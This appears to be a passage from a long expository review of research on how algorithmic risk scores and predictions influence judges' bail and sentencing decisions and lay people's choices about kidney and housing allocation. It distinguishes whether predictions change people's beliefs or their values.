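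The researchers tested this case with police reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, limited to incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The data included 9,181 killings, 103,309 rapes, 101,133 robberies and more than three million assaults. Within states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates.

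The second pattern came largely from lower arrest rates in places where Black people made up a larger share of offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents with a history of bad treatment may be less willing to cooperate. Either way, arrests would understate violence in those places. A score fitted to arrests could then make some Black defendants look safer than they are, which is the opposite of the bias critics of COMPAS usually mean.

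These findings support the view that arrests for violence are less biased against Black people than arrests for minor crimes, but they don't show that arrests for violence measure violence accurately. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of the crime, the direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes they included. Arrest rates also varied widely by place and type of offence, so scores could severely underestimate the risk of reoffending for some people, such as sex offenders. The data covered only crimes that the police knew about.

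Violent arrests are rarer than arrests overall, which makes them harder to predict. ProPublica found that COMPAS's predictions of violent recidivism in Broward County were right only 20% of the time, compared with 61% for recidivism of any kind. A developer may have to choose between a questionable outcome that can be predicted fairly well, such as any arrest, and a better one that can only be predicted poorly, such as a violent arrest.

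### Judges without scores

Judges without a risk score make their own predictions, often from the same criminal history, as survey respondents do when they see no prediction. Judges may also add other biases or treat similar defendants differently. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) point to substantial evidence of racial bias in human predictions and argue that the fair way to evaluate a risk tool is to compare it with what judges would do without it.

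*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides unusually strong support for this defence. It covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw an algorithm's scores and its recommendation to release or detain, which they could override. The researchers compared the rate of misconduct among the defendants each judge released with an estimate of what it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Since nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done, the estimate relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released almost everyone with a low score.

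Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The low-performing judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. The remaining 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

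This result doesn't fully answer the charge that scores learn from biased records, because the study counted new arrests, as well as missed court dates, as misconduct. A judge who knew about the patrols in the two-district example, and so treated people from both districts alike, would appear less skilled than the score. However, Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates or only new violent crime, so heavy policing of minor offences probably doesn't explain most of the gap. A more general worry is that a score repeats the same error wherever courts use it, while the errors of individual judges may partly cancel out.

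### A recommendation without a new prediction

In June 2011 a Kentucky law began to recommend release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. According to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, cited in The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. More than half of this increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

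*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Kentucky calculated risk levels the same way before and after the law, and judges could already ask about them. Only the low and moderate levels came with the new recommendation. About 90% of cases were in those levels, but judges had allowed release without money bail in only 32% of cases.

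Across about 131,000 cases, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, from a base of 31%. Some of this rise could have come from the predictions, because the law also required judges to consider risk levels that some had previously ignored. Albright therefore examined the boundary between scores of 13, the top of the moderate range, and 14, the bottom of the high range. Being on the moderate side raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 afterwards. The recommendation appears to account for the difference of 6.2 percentage points.

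Albright estimated how often judges had used risk levels before the law by comparing defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where both groups received the same recommendation. The estimates implied that judges had consulted the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20% or so, the recommendation itself still increased release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or about 30–40% of the 16% rate just above the cut-off.

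Albright suggests that judges were worried about blame. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, people can see the mistake, but nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. Once the legislature recommends release, it shares the blame. Judges also had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, which may have contributed, although a few words were enough. In either case, a judge could make a different decision without learning anything new about the defendant.

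*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) summarises evidence that Kentucky judges rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants. Racial gaps in pretrial release therefore grew, and the total number of people released did not increase in the end.

### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people on either side of the cut-off for being recommended for diversion from jail or prison. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges took the recommendation into account, but they diverted fewer than half of the people who received it.

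The researchers also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the scores were introduced. For nonviolent offenders, the overall rate of imprisonment didn't change, because longer sentences for high-risk people offset shorter ones for low-risk people. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise reported no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in imprisonment.

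The judges departed from the scores most clearly for young defendants. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but judges traditionally treat it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. The researchers estimated that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

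The study found no statewide effect on racial disparities, though its results didn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities increased in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges gave them harsher sentences than other defendants with the same score. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* also found that Virginia judges varied greatly in their use of risk assessment and were divided in their opinions of it.

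Judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. Pruss interviewed 15 of them, along with probation officers and staff of the commission that built the tool. Judges called it "useless" and "a waste of time". The commission's own early analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentencing. Judges who knew more about risk assessment were probably more willing to be interviewed, so Pruss is unlikely to have missed many who liked the tool.

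This is weak evidence about how judges respond to predictions, because judges saw very little of what the tool predicted. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the detailed risk information. For people with low or high scores, judges saw only the words "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a fuller report on the defendant. The commission had also changed the predicted outcome from re-arrest to reconviction, in response to complaints about racial profiling. Reconviction excludes arrests that prosecutors or courts reject, but it still misses any offence for which the police never arrest anyone.

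### A randomised trial

Judges often treat high-scoring defendants more harshly, but they might have done so without the score. To test whether the score affects decisions, researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, provided the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only in cases with an even case number. In those cases the judge received a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation. In the other cases the judge had only the usual information, including a police officer's account of the incident.

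Imai and colleagues analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge released defendants on a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no money, in 705 of 948 cases with the PSA (74.4%) and 705 of 943 without it (74.8%). Given the sample size, the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about four percentage points in either direction. Higher scores went with harsher decisions in both groups, even though the judge saw the scores in only one. Without random assignment, that pattern could easily have looked like evidence that the scores influenced the judge.

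Some evidence suggested that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, effects that would partly cancel out in the average. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences. These results are preliminary and come from the first year of a 30-month trial. The PSA could also have influenced how the judge thought about cases without a printout, which would make its measured effect too small.

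### How far do judges follow scores?

Past bias can pass through predictions into people's choices only if the predictions influence those choices. Risk scores can influence judges. In the city that Angelova's group studied, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. But the judges there also rejected 54% of recommendations to detain, and the trial in Wisconsin found almost no average effect. It is therefore not safe to assume that a biased score will produce equally biased decisions.

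The size of the effect probably depends on how much a recommendation differs from what judges already do. Kentucky's law recommended release without money bail for about 90% of defendants when judges were granting it to about a third, so there was much room for change. In Dane County, three-quarters of defendants already got a signature bond without the PSA. The fading effects in Kentucky and Virginia suggest that a study of the first few months can overstate how much a score will matter later.

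Survey respondents may react differently from judges. They have no case file or years of experience, so a predicted outcome could influence them more. But an anonymous respondent has no career to protect and doesn't need a score to make a decision look legitimate, so the fear of blame that may explain Kentucky's results would not apply. These field studies all measured judges' decisions, not whether their priorities had changed. Simulated sentencing studies and Green and Chen's experiment with lay participants come closer to testing that.

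## Changed belief or changed value: what a shift in answers means

A judge who becomes stricter after seeing a risk score may have learned that a defendant is dangerous, or may now care more about danger. The same two explanations are possible when a survey respondent changes which patient they choose after seeing a survival prediction. The fourth premise of the argument depends on telling these explanations apart.

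### Three ways to switch from A to B

In the survey example, patient A has waited five years and has stage 5 disease, while patient B has waited one year and has stage 4. Suppose a respondent gives each patient 2 points for every year of waiting, 4 points for having stage 5 disease and 1 point for every percentage point of expected five-year survival. With w for the weights and s for the survival chances the respondent believes in, A's lead over B is:

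lead = w_wait × 4 + w_stage + w_survival × (s_A − s_B)

Before seeing a prediction, the respondent guesses 80% for A and 90% for B. A leads by 2 points (8 + 4 − 10), so the respondent gives A the kidney. The survey then shows predictions of 76% for A and 94% for B. Any of three changes would reverse the choice.

| | Waiting | Stage | Survival | A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the prediction | 8 | 4 | −10 | 2 |
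| Belief change | 8 | 4 | −18 | −6 |
| Weight change | 4 | 4 | −10 | −2 |
| Substitution | 0 | 0 | −18 | −18 |

In the belief change row, the respondent accepts the new figures and keeps the same weights. In the weight change row, the respondent distrusts the figures and keeps the old guesses, but now gives a year of waiting 1 point instead of 2. Substitution means treating the prediction as a summary of the other facts and so discounting them, and in this example the respondent ignores them completely.

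In substitution, the respondent may care about waiting as much as ever but wrongly assume that the percentage already accounts for it. The resulting answers look like an extreme weight change. Dropping the disease stage would make sense if it mattered only as a clue to survival, but this respondent gave A points for being sicker, which a survival model would probably count against A.

There is little direct evidence of substitution. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, one person said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then used weekly work hours to represent quality of life after the transplant. People do sometimes let one thing represent another, though in this case a fact represented an outcome, not the reverse. Researchers could test for substitution by telling some respondents that the score ignores waiting time. Those who had stopped counting waiting time because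 they thought the score included it should start counting it again, while those who now care less about it should not.

### Informed and constructed preferences

The philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton both connect the authority of a preference to information. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Both were mainly concerned with a person's own good, but the idea can be extended to views about who should get a kidney. On this informed-preference account, values formed with the relevant facts have more authority than values formed without them. Even a change in how much weight someone gives a factor can be legitimate, for instance if they care more about survival after properly understanding what kidney failure does to people.

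The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, then put a higher price on the second bet. If people had a settled ranking of the two bets, it wouldn't reverse depending on how they were asked. According to the constructed-preference account, people partly build their answers when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. If so, a row of survival percentages would help create the priority the survey is supposed to measure.

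Not every answer is arbitrary. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, more than 99% of responses favoured the same patient in pairs the researchers designed to be uncontroversial. A prediction can influence the answer more when the respondent finds the choice close.

### Was the first answer informed?

Suppose a respondent has to choose between one patient from each group in the referral example. The survey lists an 88% chance of survival for the patient from group A and 83% for the patient from group B, and the respondent picks the patient from group A because of this difference. The respondent then learns that late referral caused it.

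The first answer used two group averages, which were accurate but may not have been the right numbers. If the hospital can still refer both patients early, each has a 90% chance. If the referrals have already happened, the hospital may be able to look up their dates, which would give a more relevant figure than the group average.

The five-point gap remains the best estimate only if nobody can find out or change when the patients see a specialist. In that case, whether the first answer was informed depends on the respondent's values. Someone who cares only about survival didn't need to know the cause of the gap, but someone who thinks a patient shouldn't lose a kidney because of earlier unfair treatment did.

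More information can also make an answer worse. Without any figures, the respondent might have tossed a coin. After seeing the percentages, they firmly chose the patient from group A, and after learning that both patients could have a 90% chance, they might go back to tossing a coin. Brandt's and Railton's accounts favour answers formed with all the relevant facts, but they don't imply that each additional fact brings an answer closer to the fully informed one.

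Respondents give the second answer with all the information they had for the first, plus the explanation about referral, which is a good reason to prefer it. A supporter of the constructed-preference account could object that the second answer isn't automatically the respondent's real value, because the explanation is also a prompt that draws attention to unfairness, just as the percentages drew attention to survival. This is a fair reason to take care in presenting the explanation. Researchers could check whether presentation affects answers by giving different respondents the same facts in different orders.

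### Simulated sentencing

Some early experiments on risk scores appeared to show weight change. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2014) reported one in which 83 law students sentenced two fictional men for stealing $100,000 worth of jewellery. One was a married executive who had stolen from his company's shops and replaced the jewels with fakes. The other was an unemployed 21-year-old who had grabbed items from an open display case. About half the students also saw a score that rated the executive as low risk and the younger man as moderate to high risk.

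Of the 43 students who did not see the risk scores, 13 gave the younger man the longer sentence, compared with 23 of the 40 who did. The scores shifted the gap between the two men's sentences by about 20 months in the executive's favour, when the average sentence was five years. Starr took this as suggestive evidence that risk scores lead people to put more weight on preventing reoffending. But some students might have thought the younger man fairly unlikely to reoffend until they saw his score. In that case their beliefs about him changed, but the weight they put on preventing reoffending may not have.

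In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a fictional drug case, with or without risk information, in which the defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent. Without risk information, the poor defendant had a 45.8% chance of jail or prison and the affluent one 59.5%, according to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*. With the same risk information about both, the chances were 61.2% for the poor defendant and 44.4% for the affluent one.

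The researchers suggest that judges first treated poverty as a partial excuse for the crime and then, after the risk information drew their attention to the future, as a sign of danger. That would be a weight change, from blame towards risk. But they also suggest that stereotypes led judges to read identical scores as a higher risk of re-arrest for the poor defendant, which would be a belief change. The study can't separate the two because it recorded the sentences but not how dangerous the judges thought each man was. The researchers also chose a borderline case to give judges as much discretion as possible, so the effect in real courtrooms is probably smaller.

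### Green and Chen's experiment

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to measure beliefs and decisions separately. They recruited 2,140 lay participants in the US online, through Amazon Mechanical Turk. 1,040 participants considered whether to release or detain defendants before trial, and the other 1,100 considered government loans for home improvements. The instructions explained that risk was not the only consideration. Detention, for example, deprives defendants of their liberty, and loans help people on low incomes.

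Within each setting, about half of the participants saw a score from 0% to 100% for each person, with no recommendation. About a quarter of all participants estimated the risk that each person would miss court, be arrested again or fail to repay the loan. The rest made decisions and gave no estimates. Green and Chen didn't ask anyone to do both, because a question about risk could itself make people give risk more weight. They used the first group's average estimate as the second group's perceived risk, separately for participants who saw the score and those who didn't.

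They then fitted the following model, where "shown" is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 otherwise:

log odds of detention or rejection = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × risk × shown

If the score changes only beliefs, people with the same perceived risk should receive the same decisions with or without it, so c and d should be zero. They were not. The model gives these chances of detention and rejection:

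| Perceived risk | Detention, no score | Detention, score shown | Loan rejection, no score | Loan rejection, score shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the pretrial setting, participants who saw the score responded more strongly to differences in risk. In the loan setting, they were stricter at every level of risk.

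To estimate the consequences, the researchers simulated decisions about 4,375 other defendants and 4,231 other loan applicants. They compared a score that changed only beliefs with one that also changed the decision process, as in the experiment. The change in the decision process lowered detention rates by 3.0 percentage points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for White defendants, so the gap between them widened from 5.6 to 7.5 points. The paper reports this as a 1.9% increase in disparity. In the loan setting, the change in the decision process raised rejections from 14.9% to 23.2%, reducing government aid by 8.3 points. Belief change alone would have lowered rejections by 7.3 points compared with showing no score, so the overall effect of the score was about one extra rejection per 100 applicants.

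Participants' stated priorities didn't match their decisions. When they divided 100 points among four goals, the averages didn't differ significantly between those who had seen the score and those who hadn't. Loan participants, for instance, gave the likelihood of repayment 39.3 points with the score and 41.0 without it. Participants who had seen the score even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. The change would therefore have appeared in weights fitted to hypothetical choices, but not in a survey that asked about values only in words.

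### Did the weights really change?

Green and Chen considered whether the score had only made participants more confident in their estimates. Greater confidence could explain why participants detained fewer low-risk defendants and more high-risk ones, but not easily why they rejected more loan applicants they saw as very low risk. Participants also reported similar confidence with and without the score.

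Averaging the estimates could also explain the pretrial result. Estimates for the same defendant had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so the average often differed greatly from what a particular decision-maker believed. This difference makes decisions look less sensitive to risk than they are. If the score brought people's estimates closer together, the average would be closer to each decision-maker's belief, and decisions would appear more sensitive to risk even if nobody's weights had changed.

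The loan result has a different weakness. The score lowered average estimates of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the people who gave those estimates could earn up to a dollar for accuracy, so they had a reason to follow the score closely. The decision-makers had no such incentive, and their beliefs may have changed much less. That could explain why the rejection rate stayed about the same (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it).

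Green and Chen reject this explanation because rejections didn't fall for almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk went down. They argue that the score would have had to lower one group's risk estimates for these applicants while raising the other's. But only about 40 participants decided on each applicant in each condition, so an applicant's rejection rate could easily differ by nine percentage points between conditions by chance. If decision-makers had ignored the score, rejections would have risen for about half of the applicants. Changes in rejection rates were related to changes in perceived risk, so decision-makers didn't ignore the score completely, and a weaker effect on their beliefs is still plausible.

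The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can predict more accurately without changing their decisions accordingly. It is weaker evidence that the score changed how much participants cared about risk.

Even if a study proved that people's choices changed while their beliefs stayed the same, their moral values might not have changed. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss for making a mistake against an algorithm's advice. Suppose a judge counts jailing someone who wouldn't have committed a crime as a loss of 1, and releasing someone who does commit one as a loss of 3. The judge will release anyone with a risk of up to 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. If ignoring advice to jail adds a personal loss of 1 when the released person commits a crime, the limit falls to 1 / (1 + 3 + 1), or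 20%. A defendant with a 22% risk now goes to jail, although the judge's beliefs and moral views are the same. Even an anonymous survey respondent may feel uneasy about contradicting a number that looks like an expert's.

### Answers that change anyway

People often change their answers even when the survey stays the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed the answers of 404 people who judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of three to five sessions. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Every profile included the same two predictions, the years of life the patient would gain and the chance that their body would reject the kidney, so a new prediction can't explain the changes.

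Participants who gave steadier answers tended to rely more on their most important consideration as the sessions went on. The researchers suggest that these participants may have been tired or working out what they thought. If an experiment introduced a prediction only in its later questions, this tendency could look like substitution.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* estimates how much people's answers change between sessions. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' choices across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with about 74% for models of different people. Limited data explains part of the disagreement, since even models fitted to a perfectly consistent rule agreed only about 88% of the time. Participants changed their answers most often when their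 fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

Random changes in people's answers won't create a consistent difference between large, randomly assigned groups, but they can distort the results of a study that compares the same people before and after they see a prediction. If 20% switch answers after seeing it and 15% would have switched anyway, the prediction may explain only about five percentage points of the switching.

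Forced choices cause a different problem. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports a small study in which one group had to choose which patient should get a kidney in each of 15 questions, while another group could also choose to flip a coin. The first group gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patients. The second group chose the coin for 30% of its answers. If those answers are split equally between the two patients, the more popular patients get 77% of the votes, and if they are left out, 89%. Both figures differ significantly from the first group's 83%, so undecided people who are forced to choose don't simply pick at random.

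McElfresh and colleagues also describe a choice between two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. A small difference in predicted survival, such as 88% against 83%, might work the same way. Respondents who consider two patients equally deserving could use it to settle a choice they would rather not make, and an analyst would then conclude that survival matters a great deal to them.

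### What a study must control for

To claim that a prediction changed a value, researchers need to randomly assign people to see the prediction or not, and keep the verifiable facts about each patient the same for both groups. They also need to know what each group believes about the outcomes, including the spread of those beliefs as well as the average. Researchers could ask the decision-makers for their estimates after their last choice, which would avoid influencing the choices, but people might adjust their estimates to justify what they had done. Comparing these estimates with those of separate participants, as in Green and Chen's design, would help reveal such adjustments.

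Researchers should tell some respondents which facts went into the score, to detect substitution. Others should answer the same questions twice without seeing a prediction, to show how many answers change anyway. A coin-flip option would identify people who use the prediction only to break a tie. The comparison group might also need an extra row of unrelated information, because a longer profile could by itself make respondents pay less attention to the other rows.

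In the usual models, a fitted weight reflects both how much a fact matters to a person and how consistently they answer. If a prediction makes someone's answers more consistent, all the weights can rise even though their priorities haven't changed. Researchers should therefore check whether the weight on survival has risen relative to the weights on waiting time and the other considerations.

Finally, they could remove the prediction and ask respondents about new pairs of patients, again measuring their beliefs about survival. If respondents still give waiting time less weight than they did before seeing the prediction, it has probably changed something more lasting than the answers they gave while they could see it.

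## Experiments on showing predictions to people who allocate scarce help

If predictions change what people care about, the change should show up in later choices, even when everyone has the same information. Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Just Resource Allocation?* with choices about housing for homeless families. Some participants saw predictions early in the survey and others did not. Later, all of them chose between families using the same predictions, and those who had seen predictions earlier were much more likely to favour families with good prospects.

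### Predictions from St. Louis records

The scarce resource in the experiment was a place in transitional housing, which provides a stable home for an extended period, along with other support. A household that misses out goes to an emergency shelter. A household does badly if it needs homeless services again within two years. Kube and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing who gets the place. A vulnerability-oriented person gives it to the household predicted to do worse in a shelter, and an outcome-oriented person gives it to the household predicted to do better in transitional housing.

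The predictions came from the records of the homeless system in St. Louis, Missouri, from 2007 to 2014. Families called a hotline, and service providers used their discretion to offer them a service or put them on a waiting list. The dataset covered 13,940 households, with 35 facts about each from its first entry into the system. The researchers fitted a model to estimate a household's chance of returning to the system under each service. The model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.75.

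These are closer to policy-conditional predictions than patient A's 76%, because each household has one figure for transitional housing and another for a shelter. But they still depend on how providers chose between the two. If providers gave transitional housing to families whose troubles they noticed but didn't record, those families would return more often, and the model would understate how much the housing helps. The researchers also used a proxy for the outcome, returns in the service and hotline records, so a family that moved to another city or gave up asking for help could look like a success.

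### Three tasks in a fixed order

The researchers recruited 520 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded people who contradicted themselves on both repeated questions in either choice task, which left 458.

In the first task, participants read facts about ten example households, such as household size, monthly income and disability. A random half also saw whether the model rated each household's chance of returning as low, medium or high under each service. Everyone then guessed the category for ten new households, assuming each received transitional housing.

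In the second task, participants saw ten pairs of households and chose which household in each pair should get the place. Each pair had one vulnerability-oriented choice and one outcome-oriented choice. Again, a random half of participants saw the model's predictions beside the descriptions.

In the third task, everyone chose using only the predictions, without the descriptions. Suppose household 1 has a high chance of returning after a shelter stay and a medium chance after transitional housing, while household 2 has a medium chance after a shelter stay and a low chance after transitional housing. A vulnerability-oriented person picks household 1, and an outcome-oriented person picks household 2. The researchers told a third of the participants to favour the neediest households and another third to favour efficiency, to check that people understood the task. The main results come from the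 179 people who received neither instruction.

Kube and colleagues scored these people from 0 to 10 on each orientation and assigned a type to anyone who scored at least 7. There were 94 outcome-oriented people, 67 vulnerability-oriented people, and 18 without a type. In simulations of random choices, about 40% of people qualified for a type, compared with 90% in the experiment. Such consistency is unusual. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes disagreement and hesitation as pervasive in studies of kidney choices, even controlled ones. The third task was probably easier because participants had only the predictions to consider.

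The three broad categories also make it hard to tell why someone chose household 2. In the example, both households improve by one category if they get the place, so the person could want the best final result or the biggest improvement. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate these aims, which can conflict. For example, a kidney raised patient A's chance of survival by 46 percentage points and patient B's by 14, but B still had the higher chance afterwards.

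### Earlier exposure and later choices

The table shows how the classified participants chose in the third task, depending on where they had already seen predictions.

| Earlier exposure to predictions | Outcome-oriented | Vulnerability-oriented | Share outcome-oriented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 23 | 34% |
| First task only | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| Second task only | 27 | 18 | 60% |
| Both tasks | 27 | 14 | 66% |

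Altogether, 82 of the 126 people with earlier exposure (65%) were outcome-oriented, compared with 12 of the 35 without it (34%). The 95% confidence interval for this difference, calculated from these counts, is roughly 13 to 49 percentage points.

Belief change does not easily explain the result, because in the third task everyone had the same kind of information about the households and no descriptions from which to make their own guesses. Greater trust in the model wouldn't explain it either, because people of both types were using its predictions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of weight change than the one by Green and Chen, who had to infer decision-makers' beliefs from other people's estimates.

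Participants learned little about how to predict from seeing the model's ratings. Those who had seen them classified an average of 4.75 of the ten new households correctly, compared with 3.69 for those who hadn't and about 3.3 expected from random guessing. Yet 70% of the people who saw predictions only in the first task were outcome-oriented two tasks later. Kube and colleagues attribute the shift to goal framing, in which a focus on outcomes leads people to treat good outcomes as the goal.

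Participants may instead have inferred that researchers who kept showing them outcomes wanted them to favour good ones. Or practice with the ratings may have made it easier to notice which household would do best in transitional housing. All three tasks took place in one survey, so the results can't show whether any change in priorities lasted even a day.

Kube and colleagues conclude that people divide into three almost equal groups: those who always prioritize outcomes, those who always prioritize vulnerability, and those who switch from vulnerability to outcomes after seeing predictions. The data don't support such a precise division, because nobody did the third task both with and without earlier exposure to predictions, so the researchers never observed a person switching. The 31-point difference is a net figure, so if exposure moved some people towards vulnerability, more than 31% must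 have moved towards outcomes. The comparison group had only 35 people, so the net figure could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth to a half.

### Predictions shown during the choice

In the second task, people who saw only descriptions made similar choices whether they were later classed as outcome-oriented or vulnerability-oriented. Out of ten choices, the outcome-oriented made an average of 4.10 that favoured the better outcome, and the vulnerability-oriented made 4.42. Among people who also saw predictions, the averages were 6.83 and 2.67.

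Kube and colleagues consider this perhaps their most salient result. They suggest that most people already had a priority but couldn't tell from the descriptions which household fitted it, and that the predictions let them act on it. If so, that would be a reason to show predictions, because decisions would be less arbitrary. They think framing also played a part, but their experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

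The researchers assigned types after the second task, and they found that seeing predictions in that task could change a person's type. Some people who count as outcome-oriented in the group with predictions might therefore have been vulnerability-oriented in the other group, so the outcome-oriented people in the two groups may not be comparable. Participants who had just used predictions to make ten choices may also have kept using the same rule in the third task, which would make their type match their earlier choices.

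Ignoring the types avoids this problem. The published averages imply that the classified participants made about 5.3 outcome-oriented choices out of ten with predictions and 4.3 without, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 0.2 to 1.9. Predictions therefore shifted about one choice in ten towards better outcomes on average, which could hide larger shifts in both directions. A survey that pooled everyone's answers would show the small average shift but not any growing disagreement between respondents.

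The effect on real decisions would depend on how often the two priorities, vulnerability and outcomes, conflict. The researchers built conflicts into the second task, but in random pairs from the St. Louis data, the priorities conflicted only 1.5% of the time when they used three risk categories. With exact probabilities, the priorities conflicted in 33.5% of pairs, and in 63.1% of cases when five households competed for one place. Some of these conflicts would involve tiny differences in probability, but a caseworker who sees exact figures still has to choose between the priorities more often than one who sees broad categories.

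### Kidney choices with and without survival chances

The survey that supplied the four rows for patients A and B was also a randomised experiment. Narayanan and colleagues asked each participant to judge 29 pairs of kidney patients. One group saw only the verifiable facts, and the other also saw the survival chances.

People's preferences changed even when both patients had the same predicted survival chance. The researchers had expected no change, because equal predictions favoured neither patient. When the predictions differed, the effect depended on which patient had the better chance and by how much. A prediction that favoured the patient people already preferred strengthened that preference.

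Equal predictions can change people's beliefs as well as their weights, so the result for equal predictions doesn't prove that weights changed. The respondent in the earlier example guessed an 80% chance of survival for A and 90% for B, which left A ahead by 2 points. If the survey then gives both patients an 85% chance, the 10-point penalty disappears and A leads by 12. The respondent has kept the same weights but learned that A isn't at a disadvantage. To rule this out, researchers would need to know what people guessed when they saw no prediction.

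In a second experiment, Narayanan and colleagues compared predictions credited to AI with predictions credited to a doctor. The AI predictions had more influence and reduced the importance of the verifiable facts more than the doctor's did. The researchers suggest that people may treat an AI prediction as a summary of the other facts. The larger reduction is indirect evidence of substitution, although people could discount the other facts for different reasons.

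Whether the survey attributed a prediction to AI or to doctors mattered less than the prediction itself. On the study's measure of influence, AI predictions scored higher than doctors' predictions by 0.072 among men and 0.080 among women. The measure was 0.276 for liberals and 0.407 for conservatives, whichever source the survey named. The gap between AI and doctors was mostly confined to people under 40, at 0.122 compared with 0.027 for older people. These group differences come from an exploratory analysis, so they may not hold up in another sample.

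Narayanan and colleagues also warn that whoever runs a survey could choose a presentation that steers people toward preferred answers. Their results show two ways to do this without changing any fact about the patients, by adding a row of predictions or by changing the predictions' named source.

### Telling people what they value

Predictions about patients can change what people believe about those patients. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by giving participants a supposed assessment of their own values, which was actually chosen at random. Participants then chose between pairs of kidney patients, all aged 40, in which one patient had a longer life expectancy and the other had more children to support.

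In a first study, 91 people judged ten pairs of patients. The researchers then told them that an AI model had assessed them as caring a lot about either life expectancy or dependents, and had them judge the same pairs again. Their choices barely changed. The researchers suggest that people had already settled on a rule, which would have been easy because one patient in each pair always had a life expectancy of 20 years and no children.

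In the next two studies, Chan and colleagues gave participants the assessment before they made any choices and worded it as a contrast, such as that they cared more about life expectancy than about dependents. They also added a comparison group that received no assessment, and in the last study they said some assessments came from "expert psychologists". The table gives the average share of choices that favoured the patient with the longer life expectancy.

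| Supposed assessment | Second study (322 people) | Third study (369 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: life expectancy matters more to you | 56% | 45% |
| AI: dependents matter more to you | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: life expectancy matters more to you | Not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: dependents matter more to you | Not tested | 42% |

Only one of these assessments had a clear effect. People who received an assessment, supposedly from psychologists, saying that they valued life expectancy chose the patient expected to live longer 20 percentage points more often than people who received no assessment. The matching AI assessment had an effect of 11 points in one study, just short of statistical significance, and 5 points in the next. The assessments about dependents had no detectable effect.

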